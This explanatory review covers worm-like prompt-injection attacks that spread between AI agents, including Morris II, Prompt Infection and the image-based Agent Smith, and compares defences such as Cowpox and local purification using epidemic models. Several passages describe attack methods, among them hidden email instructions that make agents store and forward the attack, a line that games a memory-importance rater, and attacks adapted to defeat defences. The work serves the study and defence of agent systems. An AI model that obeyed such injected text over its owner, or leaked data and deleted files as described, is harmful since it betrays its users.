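# Can Defensive Content Spread Faster Than Attacks Among Collaborating AI Agents?

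## How attacks and defences spread between AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks with tools that let it read email, search the web, run code and write files. Agents increasingly work together and read what other agents write, so malicious text can spread between them. For example, an instruction hidden in an email can lead an agent to do something its owner never asked for and then send the same instruction to another agent, which may pass it on again. Security researchers call such an attack a worm, after the self-copying programs that have spread between computers since the 1970s.

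Defenders can use the same routes by releasing a text for agents to pass along that removes the attack, blocks it or warns of it. Two cascades then compete within one agent population, a set of agents that exchange messages, files or stored memories. The attack cascade is the spread of malicious content from agent to agent, and the defensive cascade is the spread of content meant to stop it.

### What an agent stores and how it passes content on

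A language model keeps no memory between calls, so everything it works from has to be in its context, the text (and sometimes images) that the surrounding program supplies each time. The context includes the owner's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any tool results. Because context is short-lived, agents that run for days keep files. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built test agents modelled on OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, and wiped their context after every session. Two files carried information from one session to the next. MEMORY.md is a notebook that the agent writes for itself. SOUL.md holds the agent's identity and goals, and the program copies it into the system prompt at every start. Many agents also have a searchable store of old emails, documents or images. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search picks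 the few entries that look most relevant and adds them to the context before the model answers.

The model receives all of this as one stream and cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from instructions that appear in a document. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) puts this failure to separate instructions from data first among six architectural flaws behind attacks on agents. Exploiting it is called prompt injection. OpenAI has acknowledged that such attacks may never disappear completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

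Content moves between agents through direct channels, such as email replies, or through changes to a shared environment, such as a code repository or message board. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes both routes in its definition of a multi-agent system. A shared environment is harder to clean up, because an infected file keeps infecting the agents that read it even after someone has cleaned the agent that wrote it.

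Suppose an assistant receives an email with a hidden instruction to keep a note of the text and repeat it in outgoing mail. The program loads the email into the model's context, and the model treats the instruction as legitimate and writes it to the memory file. The context disappears when the session ends, but the next morning the program loads the memory file, where the instruction now appears as the agent's own note. When another agent writes about something unrelated, the first agent includes the planted text in its reply, and the second agent stores that reply. The text has spread without any person clicking on anything. The chain can fail at any step. The model may ignore the instruction or paraphrase it until it no longer works, or a memory search may never retrieve it.

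An instruction to copy an attack can be disguised as a routine request. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes a simulated case from OpenAI in which a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The email contained hidden instructions to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system could index it. The agent complied, so its reply passed the hidden instructions on to the recipient.

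### The first demonstrations

The first worm to spread through text of this kind appeared in March 2024. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named it Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm, and released it only among email assistants on their own laptops. The assistants answered mail automatically, drawing on old emails they retrieved. The first assistant stored a poisoned email. When a third party later wrote in and the search retrieved the poisoned email as relevant, the model copied the attack into its reply, along with email addresses and phone numbers from other retrieved messages.

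The worm spreads only if the search retrieves the email and the model then reproduces it, so the two chances multiply. Cohen and colleagues measured both with 50 real emails from one author's account, and found that adding more emails to the context raised the first chance but lowered the second. When Google's Gemini Pro received 5 to 15 old emails as context, the search retrieved the poisoned one only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, but the model then copied it every time, which made one new host for every 10 to 20 emails received. With 35 to 50 emails in the context, retrieval rose to between 65 and 100 per cent and successful copying fell to 30 per cent or less. The worm spread fastest at context sizes in between, with one new host for every two to five emails. These rates are rough because they come from 25 incoming test emails. A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees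 of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that version's result for one configuration as about one new assistant per five generated messages.

In October 2024, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) moved from email to agents that work or live together. In the first experiment, agents passed work down a line, each seeing only part of the history. An injection that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent, but a self-copying one could go further. The second experiment simulated a small town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one compromised at the start. The attack reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10 and by turn 6.3 in a town of 20. Going by the percentages in the paper, it took about 11 turns in a town of 50, little more than twice as long as in a town of 10.

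Whether the attack survived in the town depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned. GPT-4o rated the plain attack text 1.94, so ordinary memories crowded it out and the infection disappeared after about three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a line telling the rating model to give the top score. The model gave it a 10 every time, and the attack spread throughout the town.

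Agent Smith, an attack published in February 2024, a month before Morris II, spread through an image rather than text. More text-based attacks followed in 2026. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw agents in which the infection lasted beyond a single exchange, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes attacks that crossed between different agent frameworks in chains of three hops. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had produced self-copying injections that worked on OpenAI's models. Cross reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) that OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the injection inside a simulation, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside it.

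### Cures, patches and warnings

Defensive content can be a cure, a patch or a warning, and one message may be more than one of these. A cure removes the attack from an agent that already holds it, for instance by getting the agent to delete a planted note. A patch changes a healthy agent so that the attack will not work on it. A warning only describes the attack and leaves the agent to act on the description. In every case, an agent is susceptible while it is open to either side's content, infected while it acts on the attack, and cured once it holds the defensive content. A seed is an agent in which one side plants its content at the start.

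Operators deliver most of today's protection centrally, by retraining the model, editing the system prompt or changing the software, so it does not spread from agent to agent. OpenAI trains its production models against GPT-Red's attacks. When the security firm Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT that allowed worm-like propagation, OpenAI fixed it for everyone on December 16, 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a system of six agents, and four defences built into the system's architecture cut the attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas. The system prompt is the most trusted part of an agent's input, so this result does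 not show how well the same warning would work as a message from an unknown sender.

Where central delivery is possible it is plainly the better option, since there is no race to run. Its limit is ownership. No single party can edit the system prompts of agents that belong to thousands of people and companies, and those agents may still write to each other every day. Central protection can also fail against an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it. Lee and Tiwari tried marking agents' messages with a special symbol, which at first stopped every attack. They then rewrote the attack to neutralise the symbol, and 76 per cent of attempts succeeded. (Combining the symbol with a label naming the agent that sent each message brought the figure back to zero.)

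### A simple model of the spread

Epidemiologists have a standard starting point for questions of this sort, the susceptible-infected model. Every agent is in one of the two states, contacts are random, and an infected agent stays infected. If *I* of *N* agents are infected, and each would infect *b* others per round in a wholly susceptible population, then the number of new infections in a round is about

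*b* × *I* × (*N* − *I*) / *N*.

The last factor is the share of agents still susceptible. This share is close to one at the start, so the attack multiplies at a steady pace, called its growth rate. The share shrinks towards zero as the attack runs out of targets.

Suppose one agent in a group of 100 is infected. Each infected agent writes to two random agents per round, and half of the messages to susceptible agents infect them, so *b* is 1. The average number of infected agents grows over nine rounds from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 15, 27, 47, 72, 92 and 99. This is the S-shaped (logistic) curve that Lee and Tiwari observed in their town. The number of infected agents a defender faces depends heavily on the head start, meaning the time between the first infection and the release of the defensive content. It is 8 after three rounds and 47 after six.

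Real agents do not stay infected for ever, because owners delete files and old emails drop out of the search results. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, takes this into account. It is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before it stops being infectious, while nearly all the others are still susceptible. If operators in the example clean each infected agent after three rounds, *R*₀ is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The attack tends to grow if *R*₀ is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1, even if nobody develops a cure. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts. If one conversation passes on the infection with probability *p*, the infection tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/*p* others, which is more than five if one conversation in five passes it on.

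There are few estimates of *R*₀ for actual agents. Cohen reported in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025) that each client infected with the later version of Morris II compromised 20 new ones within the first one to three days, which would make *R*₀ at least 20 in that laboratory set-up. The threshold can also be used to judge partial protection. If the 4.2 per cent left over in the six-agent system were the chance of infection per contact, an infected agent would need about 24 contacts to infect one other, and a busy email assistant might have that many in a day. This is only a rough guide, because the 4.2 per cent is an average over different attacks.

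### Two meanings of winning

A defender can aim to limit current infection (the share of agents infected now) or cumulative infection (the share infected at least once so far). Current infection can be low even when cumulative infection is high.

Suppose the defender of the same 100 agents has a cure that spreads exactly as fast as the attack. Each cured agent writes to two others per round, and half of the messages take hold, whether the recipient is susceptible or infected. The conversion rate is the chance that an agent holding one content converts an agent holding the other in a single contact. It is 0.5 for the cure and zero for the attack, since cured agents stay cured. If both contents reach an agent in the same round, the cure prevails. These assumptions favour the defender. The table compares two release dates for the cure with a patch that does not spread, which the defender installs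 in 70 agents beforehand. Coverage is the number of agents that a defender seeds or protects directly, so it is 70 for the patch and one for the cure at either release date.

| Defence | Infected in the end | Infected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Cure in one agent, released together with the attack | 0 | 31 |
| Cure in one agent, released three rounds later | 0 | 82 |
| Patch in 70 agents before the attack, no cure | 30 | 30 |

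By round 12, the late cure has reached 99 agents, and on average fewer than one is still infected. However, 82 agents carried the attack at some point, including 63 at once at the peak in round 8. The cure started from a single agent and was still rare when the attack was growing fastest. The patch leaves more agents infected at the end because it never clears the 30 it missed, but 52 fewer agents are ever infected than with the late cure.

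Which column matters depends on what the attack does to an agent. In one of OpenAI's simulations, Cross writes, an injection made the agent delete a folder of reports and then copy the injection into a file. A cure that arrives one round later can remove the injection but can't restore the folder. Nor can a late cure undo the harm from Morris II, whose replies sent out private addresses and phone numbers as they infected the next assistant. For attacks like these, only cumulative infection measures the damage, and the late cure has failed for 82 owners out of 100. An attack that makes agents add advertising or propaganda to their messages does most of its harm gradually, for as long as the agents stay infected. A late cure still prevents much of that harm, while the patch would leave 30 agents sending out propaganda indefinitely.

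## A curing image against an infectious image: Agent Smith, Cowpox and local removal

Cowpox is a cure that spreads from agent to agent. Researchers built it to counter Agent Smith, a 2024 attack that spreads through an image, and tested it on 128 simulated agents that chat about pictures. It eventually cleared the attack from almost every agent, but about nine in ten had carried the attack before then. Another team has since argued that the cure makes the agents too alike and that each agent should clean its own memory instead. The attack and both defences were tested in nearly the same simulation, so their results can be compared closely.

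### The test world

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulates a simple world of agents that share what they see. In most runs, every agent uses the same vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Each agent plays a character with its own name and personality. It keeps a text history of its last three chats and an album of up to ten images. Both are queues, so once they are full, each new entry replaces the oldest.

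In every round, the program randomly divides the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them off. The questioner writes a short plan for the chat, based on its history. A retrieval model called CLIP then converts the plan and every image in the questioner's album into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the image whose vector is most similar to the plan's. The questioner sends that image with a question about it, and the answerer replies. Both agents store the text of the chat, but only the answerer adds the image to its album. An image that CLIP rarely picks therefore hardly spreads.

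The agents have no other work to do and cannot refuse an image. These conditions make it easy for an attacker to spread an infectious image, and also for a defender to spread a curing one.

### How Agent Smith spreads

An infectious image must come first in the search whatever the plan is, make the questioner ask the attacker's chosen harmful question, and make the answerer give the harmful answer. Gu and colleagues started from an ordinary picture and computed small changes that did all three across 512 chats recorded in a healthy population. They made the changes either faintly over the whole picture or only in a thin border around it. The attacker only has to put the finished image into one agent's album.

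In a population of 256 agents, about 10 per cent were acting on the attack in round 8, more than 80 per cent in round 16 and about 98 per cent in round 24. An attacker who had to break into agents directly, at one per round, would have reached only 32 of them after 32 rounds. Ordinary injected instructions, whether in text or printed on an image, infected no agents. The attack sometimes failed when the border was only four pixels wide. Some images still moved from album to album, but the agents that carried them often didn't produce the harmful text, or didn't produce it in the exact words that Gu and colleagues required for a success.

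The equation for the spread is close to the susceptible-infected model, with recovery added. Let *i* be the share of agents infected, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a susceptible answerer, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. A chat pairs an infected questioner with a susceptible answerer with probability *i*(1 − *i*), and there is one chat for every two agents, so

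change in *i* per round = ½β*i*(1 − *i*) − γ*i*.

The attack persists if β is more than twice γ, and the infected share then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise, the attack dies out however many agents it starts with. This is the usual threshold at a basic reproduction number (*R*₀) of 1. An infected agent asks questions in half of all rounds and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so *R*₀ is β/(2γ).

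Agents recover only when the infectious image drops out of the album. An agent answers every second round on average, so replacing all ten images in its album takes about 20 rounds, and γ is about 0.05. In practice γ is lower, because infected partners keep supplying fresh copies. For the attack to die out by itself, β would have to be 0.1 or less, but a well-made infectious image has a β close to 1. Smaller albums speed up recovery, but not enough to stop the attack. With albums of two images instead of ten, one version of the attack still had 90 per cent of the agents infected at the same time, in round 23 instead of round 18.

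Gu and colleagues also solved the equation for the time the attack needs. Starting from one agent among *N*, the number of rounds to reach a given share is

*T* = 2/(β − 2γ) × (ln *N* + a constant that depends on the share).

The time needed to infect a population grows with the logarithm of its size, so at the maximum speed (β = 1 and γ = 0) a population a thousand times larger takes only about 14 more rounds. The paper's title refers to a single image that jailbreaks a million agents, and in the largest simulation almost all of a million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, however, Gu and colleagues started with the image in 1,024 albums. By their formula, starting with a single agent would have taken about 14 more rounds, so the spread would still have been fast.

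Any defense that lowers β to 2γ or below is certain to end the attack, but Gu and colleagues left open how to build one.

### How Cowpox makes a cure

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) offers an answer. It is named after the mild cattle disease that once protected people against smallpox. The defender fully controls a few agents, typically four out of 128 (about 3 per cent), and has no control over the others. A company is in this position when its agents talk to many agents that belong to somebody else.

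A defender agent chats like any other, but after each of its answers an inspector (the same vision-language model with a different prompt) judges whether the text is malicious. The program picks the inspector's prompt at random from a pool, so that an attacker can't tailor the harmful text to one known prompt. In a test on single answers, 84.7 per cent of the inspector's verdicts were right, 12.5 per cent were missed attacks and 2.8 per cent were false alarms. Wu and colleagues argue that this modest accuracy is enough, because a defender agent will meet a spreading image again and get another chance to catch it, and so few agents run the check that false alarms do little harm.

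Once the inspector raises an alarm, the defender agent uses the suspicious image to build a cure in one of two ways. It can adjust the pixels of the infectious image itself so that the image scores even higher in the search. Wu and colleagues found that these adjustments usually remove the harmful effect as a by-product, and that agents then described the image much as they had described the original harmless picture. Alternatively, the defender can start from a harmless picture it has seen before and adjust it until it outscores the infectious image. Both methods use the score for plans written by an agent whose chat history already contains the harmful text, because the cure has to outrank the infectious image for those plans.

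The defender agent then replaces the infectious image in its album with the cure. The next time it is a questioner, the search is likely to pick the cure, and the partner receives it like any other image. If the partner is infected, the cure outscores the infectious image in the partner's album, so the partner begins to pass on the cure. A healthy partner is immune for as long as the cure stays in its album.

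Wu and colleagues follow one agent, a mouse character called Mary. Mary received the infectious image in round 3 and was passing it on by round 4. This lasted until round 25, when an agent called Leanna sent Mary the cure. The cure scored only slightly higher than the infectious image, but in round 26 Mary sent out the cure instead. The infectious image was still in Mary's album and would leave only when newer images pushed it out.

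### When the cure replaces the attack

With a cure in circulation there are three kinds of agent. Let *s*, *i* and *c* be the shares that are susceptible, infected and cured. A chat can change only the answerer, and four kinds of chat matter:

- An infected questioner infects a susceptible answerer with chance β.
- A cured questioner cures a susceptible answerer with chance δ.
- A cured questioner cures an infected answerer with chance ε.
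- An infected questioner infects a cured answerer with chance η.

The last two chances, ε and η, are the conversion rates of the cure and the attack. A cured questioner meets an infected answerer exactly as often as an infected questioner meets a cured answerer, with probability *i* × *c* per chat, so only the difference between ε and η counts:

change in *i* = ½[β*is* − (ε − η)*ic*]

change in *c* = ½[δ*cs* + (ε − η)*ic*]

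Wu and colleagues prove that the cure takes over whenever ε is greater than η. They assume that agents don't recover by themselves and that the cure works as well on susceptible agents as on infected ones, so δ equals ε. The change in *c* then simplifies to ½[ε*c*(1 − *c*) − η*ic*]. The infected share *i* can never be larger than 1 − *c*, so the change is at least ½(ε − η)*c*(1 − *c*). This is positive as long as ε is greater than η and some agents, but not all, are cured. The cured share must therefore keep rising until it reaches 100 per cent, which leaves no room for infected agents. (It is one instance of a more general question, which of two contagions on a network survives.)

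Wu and colleagues' condition does not contain β, so a cure with a higher conversion rate will eventually replace the attack however fast the attack spreads among susceptible agents. But β determines how many agents carry the attack in the meantime, so a defender can meet the condition and still fail if success is measured by cumulative infection.

Replacement can also be slow. Suppose the conversion advantage, ε − η, is 0.2 and no susceptible agents are left, with 127 agents infected and one cured. The change in *c* is then 0.1 × *c*(1 − *c*) per round, and the ratio of cured to infected agents grows by about 10 per cent a round. To go from 1:127 to 127:1, the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 16,000, which takes about 97 rounds. Starting with 16 cured agents instead of one saves about 29 rounds, but doubling the advantage to 0.4 saves more, about 48 rounds, even with a single cured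 agent.

### Results with four defender agents

Wu and colleagues ran four versions of the attack, two with borders and two with faint changes to the whole image, and tried both ways of making the cure. The table gives the range of results across these runs, as percentages of the 128 agents.

| | No defence | Four defender agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative infection, round 24 | 87–100 | 70–86 |
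| Cumulative infection, round 32 | 94–100 | 84–92 |
| Current infection, round 32 | 81–91 | 51–64 |
| Current infection, round 50 | 94–99 | 0–3 |
| Highest current infection | 99–100 | 55–78 |

(The published figures for round 16 are less reliable. Some of them put current infection above cumulative infection, which is impossible.)

The defender controlled only 3 per cent of the agents, and the cure had almost eliminated the attack by round 50. But about 90 per cent of the agents had already acted on the attack at least once by round 32. Compared with no defence, the cure spared roughly one agent in ten. That may be acceptable if the harmful output is a rude remark about a picture. But Gu and colleagues also made agents output a harmful command in a format that other software would carry out, and the cure came too late to protect most agents from that kind of attack.

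Once the cure was common, it worked faster than in the example above. In one run, current infection fell from 55 per cent in round 32 to below 10 per cent by round 38. With an advantage of 0.2, this would have taken about 24 rounds. The cure was probably faster because the search returns only the top image. A cure that scores slightly higher for almost every plan is returned by almost every search, so a small edge in score becomes a large edge in conversion. Infected agents also write plans that favour the infectious image, and as the harmful text disappears from their histories, those plans disappear too, which speeds up the cure further.

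Most of the damage therefore happened before the cure was common, and much of it before the cure existed. A defender agent can't build a cure until the attack reaches it. If the attack reaches agents in random order, a lone defender agent will on average be the 64th of the other 127 to receive it. With four defender agents, the first receives it at about the 26th infection, and with 16, at about the eighth. Adding defender agents therefore starts the cure sooner, as well as giving it more places to spread from. In the experiments, increasing the number of defender agents from one to 16 cut the peak share of agents infected at one time from nearly 100 per cent to about 40 per cent, and the attack began to lose its power to infect about ten rounds sooner.

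The same reasoning helps explain two other results. When Wu and colleagues increased the population from 128 to 512 agents but kept four defender agents, the peak came later and was higher. The attack still first reaches a defender agent when about a fifth of the population is infected, but the cure then has to spread from one agent in 512 instead of one in 128. Starting the attack in up to 16 agents instead of one made the peak come earlier but barely changed its height, since a quicker attack also reaches the defender agents sooner.

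Agents with smaller albums lost the infectious image sooner, which lowered the peak of current infection, but they also lost the cure sooner and became susceptible again, so cumulative infection ended up higher. Longer chat histories helped the defence. An agent retrieves the cure only while its history still contains traces of the attack, so a longer history keeps it spreading the cure for longer.

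### Does every infectious image have a cure?

An adaptive attacker can study the cure because it arrives in the attacker's own album. Wu and colleagues simulated an attacker who, in round 65, when the first attack was almost gone, altered a copy of the cure until it outscored the original and caused the harmful output again, then released it. The second wave peaked much lower than the first, so some agents were evidently immune to the new image as well.

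Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the attacker's image must both score high in the search and trigger a particular harmful output, while the defender's image only needs to score high. They conclude that every infectious image has a cure, because the defender can choose from a larger set of images and the best available cure must score at least as high as the best infectious image.

The argument has a gap because "at least as high" allows a tie, but the proof that the cure takes over requires ε to be strictly greater than η. If they are equal, the conversion terms cancel, and once no susceptible agents are left, the infected share stays constant on average. Chance then decides which side disappears, and a single cured agent among 127 infected ones has a 1 in 128 chance of winning. A tie is plausible because the search compares vectors of fixed length, so there is a maximum score, and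 both sides will approach it if each keeps trying to outscore the other.

The defender's task is also harder than the argument assumes. The argument considers only the cure's score, not whether it is harmless, so the infectious image would count as its own cure. A real cure has to score high without causing the harmful output. This constraint is surely easier to satisfy than the requirement to cause one exact output, and the experiments support this.

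Even if a suitable cure always exists, a defender agent still has to notice the attack, and the inspector looks only for plainly malicious text. It might never detect an attack that made agents recommend one product slightly more often. The defender also needs a working copy of the retrieval model to compute the cure, though this may be less limiting than it seems. When Wu and colleagues mixed agents with two different vision-language models and two retrieval models, the attack became weaker and the cure worked almost as well as before, because the cure has to influence only the retrieval model, while the attack also has to influence the vision-language model.

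Finally, a cure takes time to make and spread, and the attacker moves first. Each new infectious image spreads freely until it reaches a defender agent that recognises it. The experiment allowed the attacker one new image. An attacker who released another every 50 rounds could still reach many agents each time, even if a cure eventually overtook each image.

### When every agent retrieves the same picture

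Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object to the cure even where it works. The curing image spreads the same way as the attack, because agents' searches select it. So even after the population has fully recovered, every agent keeps picking the same picture, whatever it had planned to talk about. In their view, this suppresses the infection without restoring the agents' earlier behavior.

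They measure the loss with retrieval entropy, which is zero when all agents retrieve the same image and rises as their choices become more varied and even. The population's entropy depends on the mix of healthy, infected and cured agents. Cured agents nearly always retrieve the cure, so their entropy is close to zero, and the population's entropy must also approach zero as the cured share approaches 100 per cent.

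In the experiments, the attack cut total entropy over 64 rounds to between 27 and 29 per cent of its level in a healthy population when there was no defence, and to between 41 and 60 per cent with Cowpox. The loss with Cowpox is still serious, though well short of the complete collapse that the theory predicts in the long run. The text of the agents' chats was less affected. In most runs with Cowpox it was about as varied as in a healthy population, although its overall content had drifted away from what healthy agents talk about.

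Wu and colleagues noticed this problem too. They report that defender agents tend to send out only one or two different cures, which may make conversations monotonous, and they suggest making each new cure from a different picture. They also had GPT-4o grade the agents' answers to ordinary requests, and found that quality dropped sharply under attack and recovered once the cure had spread. So the agents could still do tasks that someone gave them directly. The problem would matter more for agents that depend on their own searches, such as an email assistant, which would be of little use if it retrieved the same old message for every query, even a harmless one.

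### Removing the image inside each agent

Ma and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't spread between agents. In Foresight-Guided Local Purification, every agent checks its own album before it chats with anyone and deletes images that look infectious. The check exploits what makes Agent Smith contagious. An infectious image has to be retrieved whatever the plan and produce the same harmful text whoever is speaking, so an infected agent should behave in much the same way whatever character it plays.

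To test this, the agent holds rehearsal chats with itself. By default, it takes on four characters from a prepared list and pairs them off for two rehearsals. In each one, a character writes a plan, retrieves an image from the agent's real album and asks a question, and the other character answers. The agent then measures how varied the retrieved images were, using retrieval entropy, and how much the two conversations differed in meaning. With only two rehearsals, the result of the entropy test depends only on whether both retrieved the same image. If both measures fall below thresholds taken from healthy agents, the agent counts as infected.

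The check shows that an infectious image is present but not which one it is. To find it, the agent compares its latest rehearsals with those from the previous round. If their content has changed abruptly, the infection is probably new, so the agent deletes the newest image and chat. If the content is stable, the image has probably been there for some time, so the agent splits the album in half and repeats the check on each half. It keeps splitting any part that fails the check until that part contains three images or fewer, then deletes it.

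For an album of ten images, the search ends with a group of two or three, and the method deletes the whole group, although usually only one of the images is infectious. In a test on 1,000 agents with various levels of infection, the method removed 97.7 per cent of the infectious images and kept 80.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Deleting the newer half of each album removed 51.7 per cent of the infectious images.

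In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues infected four of 128 agents at the start. Cumulative infection never exceeded 5.47 per cent, or seven agents, so the attack reached at most three beyond the original four. In most runs cumulative infection was zero, because the four agents had deleted the image before the first chat. Retrieval entropy stayed at the level of a healthy population. Starting with 32 infected agents caused a brief spike, which the agents cleared within two or three rounds. The results also held for three other vision-language models, although with one, InternVL2, entropy dropped to 54 per cent of the healthy level.

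### Why the two papers disagree about Cowpox

Ma and colleagues ran Cowpox in the same experiments, and it did worse than in Wu and colleagues' paper. Cumulative infection often came close to 100 per cent, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported about 90 per cent at round 32 and less than 95 per cent through round 64.

One difference is that Ma and colleagues started with four infected agents, while Wu and colleagues started with one. By the infection equation, this puts the attack about three rounds ahead in Ma and colleagues' runs. The actual gap was much larger. Without any defence, the attack took 11 or 12 rounds to reach 85 per cent cumulative infection in those runs, but 18 to 24 in Wu and colleagues' runs.

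The original Agent Smith experiments help settle which is more typical. There, the attack needed about 16 rounds to reach 85 per cent of 256 agents. Halving the population and starting with four infected agents should cut this to about 11, which matches Ma and colleagues' result. Wu and colleagues seem to have tested their cure against a slower attack than the original, which leaves more time for a cure to save susceptible agents.

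Both papers tested the same four versions of the attack on the same model, but their figures for cumulative infection are compatible only for the stronger of the two whole-image versions. In Ma and colleagues' run of that version, current infection peaked at 41 per cent with Cowpox and fell to 7 per cent by round 24. This is better than Wu and colleagues' own result, but cumulative infection still ended at 94.5 per cent. With the other three versions, every agent in Ma and colleagues' runs was infected at some point. Cowpox also worked poorly with other models. With Qwen2-VL, cumulative infection again reached 100 per cent, and two thirds of the agents were still acting on the attack in round 24. Ma and colleagues report figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP that are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error. In both papers, the cure reduces current infection after nearly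 every agent has carried the attack.

### Three per cent of the agents or all of them

Local removal keeps cumulative infection to about 5 per cent at worst, compared with 90 per cent or more under Cowpox. But it achieves this by running on every agent, while Cowpox needs only 3 per cent of them. Local removal is therefore closer to a patch than to a defensive cascade, and it has the same limitation as a patch, since each owner has to install it.

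Ma and colleagues did not test what happens when only some agents run the check, but the infection equation allows an estimate. Suppose a share *f* of the agents clean themselves perfectly and never pass the image on. The attack then persists among the rest if β(1 − *f*) is greater than 2γ. With β at 1 and γ at 0.05, the defender must cover 90 per cent of the agents for the attack to die out. If the defender covered half, the attack would settle at 40 per cent of all agents, or four out of five of the unprotected ones. A spreading cure would eventually reach the unprotected agents too.

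The check also takes a lot of computation. A population of 128 has 64 real chats per round, but two rehearsals per agent add 256 simulated ones, before any agent searches its album. The rehearsals can hardly be cut back, because with two characters instead of four, the check found only 7.5 per cent of the infected agents instead of 91 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest running the rehearsals while agents are idle, which would help with delays but wouldn't reduce the total computation. The check also wrongly flagged about 6 or 7 per cent of healthy agents, so an agent that ran it every round could expect around four false alarms in 64 rounds, and might lose a few harmless memories each time.

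No one has shown that local removal can withstand an adaptive attacker, either. Ma and colleagues argue that it should, because an image can't spread well without making agents behave alike, which is what the check detects. But the check raises an alarm only when both measures are low. An attacker could therefore aim for an image that is still retrieved in every search but makes each character express the harmful message in its own way, so that the conversations look varied. Gu and colleagues had no reason to design Agent Smith's images this way, since they counted only exact repetitions of the harmful text as a success. Wu and colleagues at least let an attacker respond to their cure once.

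## Two contagions on one network: which one survives

Cowpox's cure replaces Agent Smith if the cure has the higher conversion rate, but the proof of this assumes that agents pair off at random and never lose the cure or the attack once they hold it. Real agents write mostly to the same contacts, and they forget. Years before anyone built AI agents, researchers studied two contagions under these conditions to understand flu strains, rumours and rival products. Their best-known result is that the stronger contagion eliminates the weaker one, even if it is only slightly stronger. AI agents only partly meet the assumptions behind this result, and when those assumptions fail, an attack can persist alongside the cure or eliminate it.

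### Why the stronger contagion takes everything

*Winner Takes All* (Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, 2012) proves the result for any fixed network in which a chain of two-way links connects every pair of agents. Each agent holds one contagion, the other or neither, and can't catch one while it holds the other. A holder passes its contagion to each susceptible neighbour at rate β and loses it at rate γ, after which it can catch either again. Each contagion's rates must be the same for every agent, a condition that Prakash and colleagues call fair play, but the two contagions may have different rates.

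The strength of a contagion is

σ = λ × β/γ.

The ratio β/γ is the average number of times a holder would pass the contagion along one link before losing it. The other factor, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix, a table with a 1 for every linked pair of agents and a 0 for every other pair. If every agent starts with the number 1, and each agent's number is repeatedly replaced with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the total eventually grows by an average factor of λ per step. If every agent has ten links, λ is 10. It is also 10 for a hub linked to 100 agents that have no other links, although the average agent in that network has only about two links. Hubs raise λ because a contagion that reaches a hub spreads to many agents, which can later pass it back. A single contagion persists if its strength is above 1, so strength is the network equivalent of *R*₀.

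With two contagions, the stronger one survives if its strength is above 1, and the other dies out, because both need the same susceptible agents. In a steady state, a surviving contagion must exactly replace its losses, and it can spread only along links to susceptible agents. Weighting each link by how often the agent at its end is susceptible gives a thinned network, and a contagion holds steady only if β/γ times the largest eigenvalue of that network equals 1. The thinned network is the same for both contagions, so both can meet this condition only if they have the same β/γ. Otherwise, the stronger one spreads until it only just replaces its losses, and by then the weaker one can no longer replace its own.

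Suppose 1,000 agents are all linked to each other. If all the others are susceptible, an agent holding the attack infects two of them per round and loses the attack after two rounds on average, so the attack's strength is 4. A cured agent cures only 0.6 others per round but keeps the cure for ten rounds, so the cure's strength is 6. Alone, the attack would settle at 75 per cent of the agents. The remaining quarter would be susceptible, so each cured agent would cure 6 × ¼ = 1.5 others before losing the cure, and the cure would spread. The cure settles at five sixths of the agents. Each infected agent then infects only 4 × ⅙ ≈ 0.67 others, and the attack dies out.

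The cure takes a long time to displace the attack. If each side starts with one agent, the equations predict that the attack will infect nearly three quarters of the population by round 7. The cure doesn't catch up until around round 83, and the attack is down to its last agent around round 135. By round 83, the average agent has caught the attack more than 20 times. The theorem therefore guarantees that few agents will be infected in the end, but every agent can have been infected by then. The delay is partly because the cure can't take hold in an agent until that agent loses the attack. Cowpox's cure converts infected agents directly, an advantage that this model leaves out.

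The proof works with averages, so it ignores the chance that a cure disappears while only a few agents hold it. Prakash and colleagues checked the averages in simulations with strengths of 6 and 4, starting each contagion in 30 places. The weaker one died out on a map of 3,995 internet networks and on a model of the social contacts of 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. They also cite Google searches, where Facebook displaced MySpace and Blu-ray displaced HD-DVD, but that evidence is much weaker because nobody had measured the products' strengths beforehand. They give Apple's computers as a counterexample. Some buyers strongly prefer them, which violates fair play and lets them survive beside Windows. An attack that works unusually well on one kind of agent could survive in the same way.

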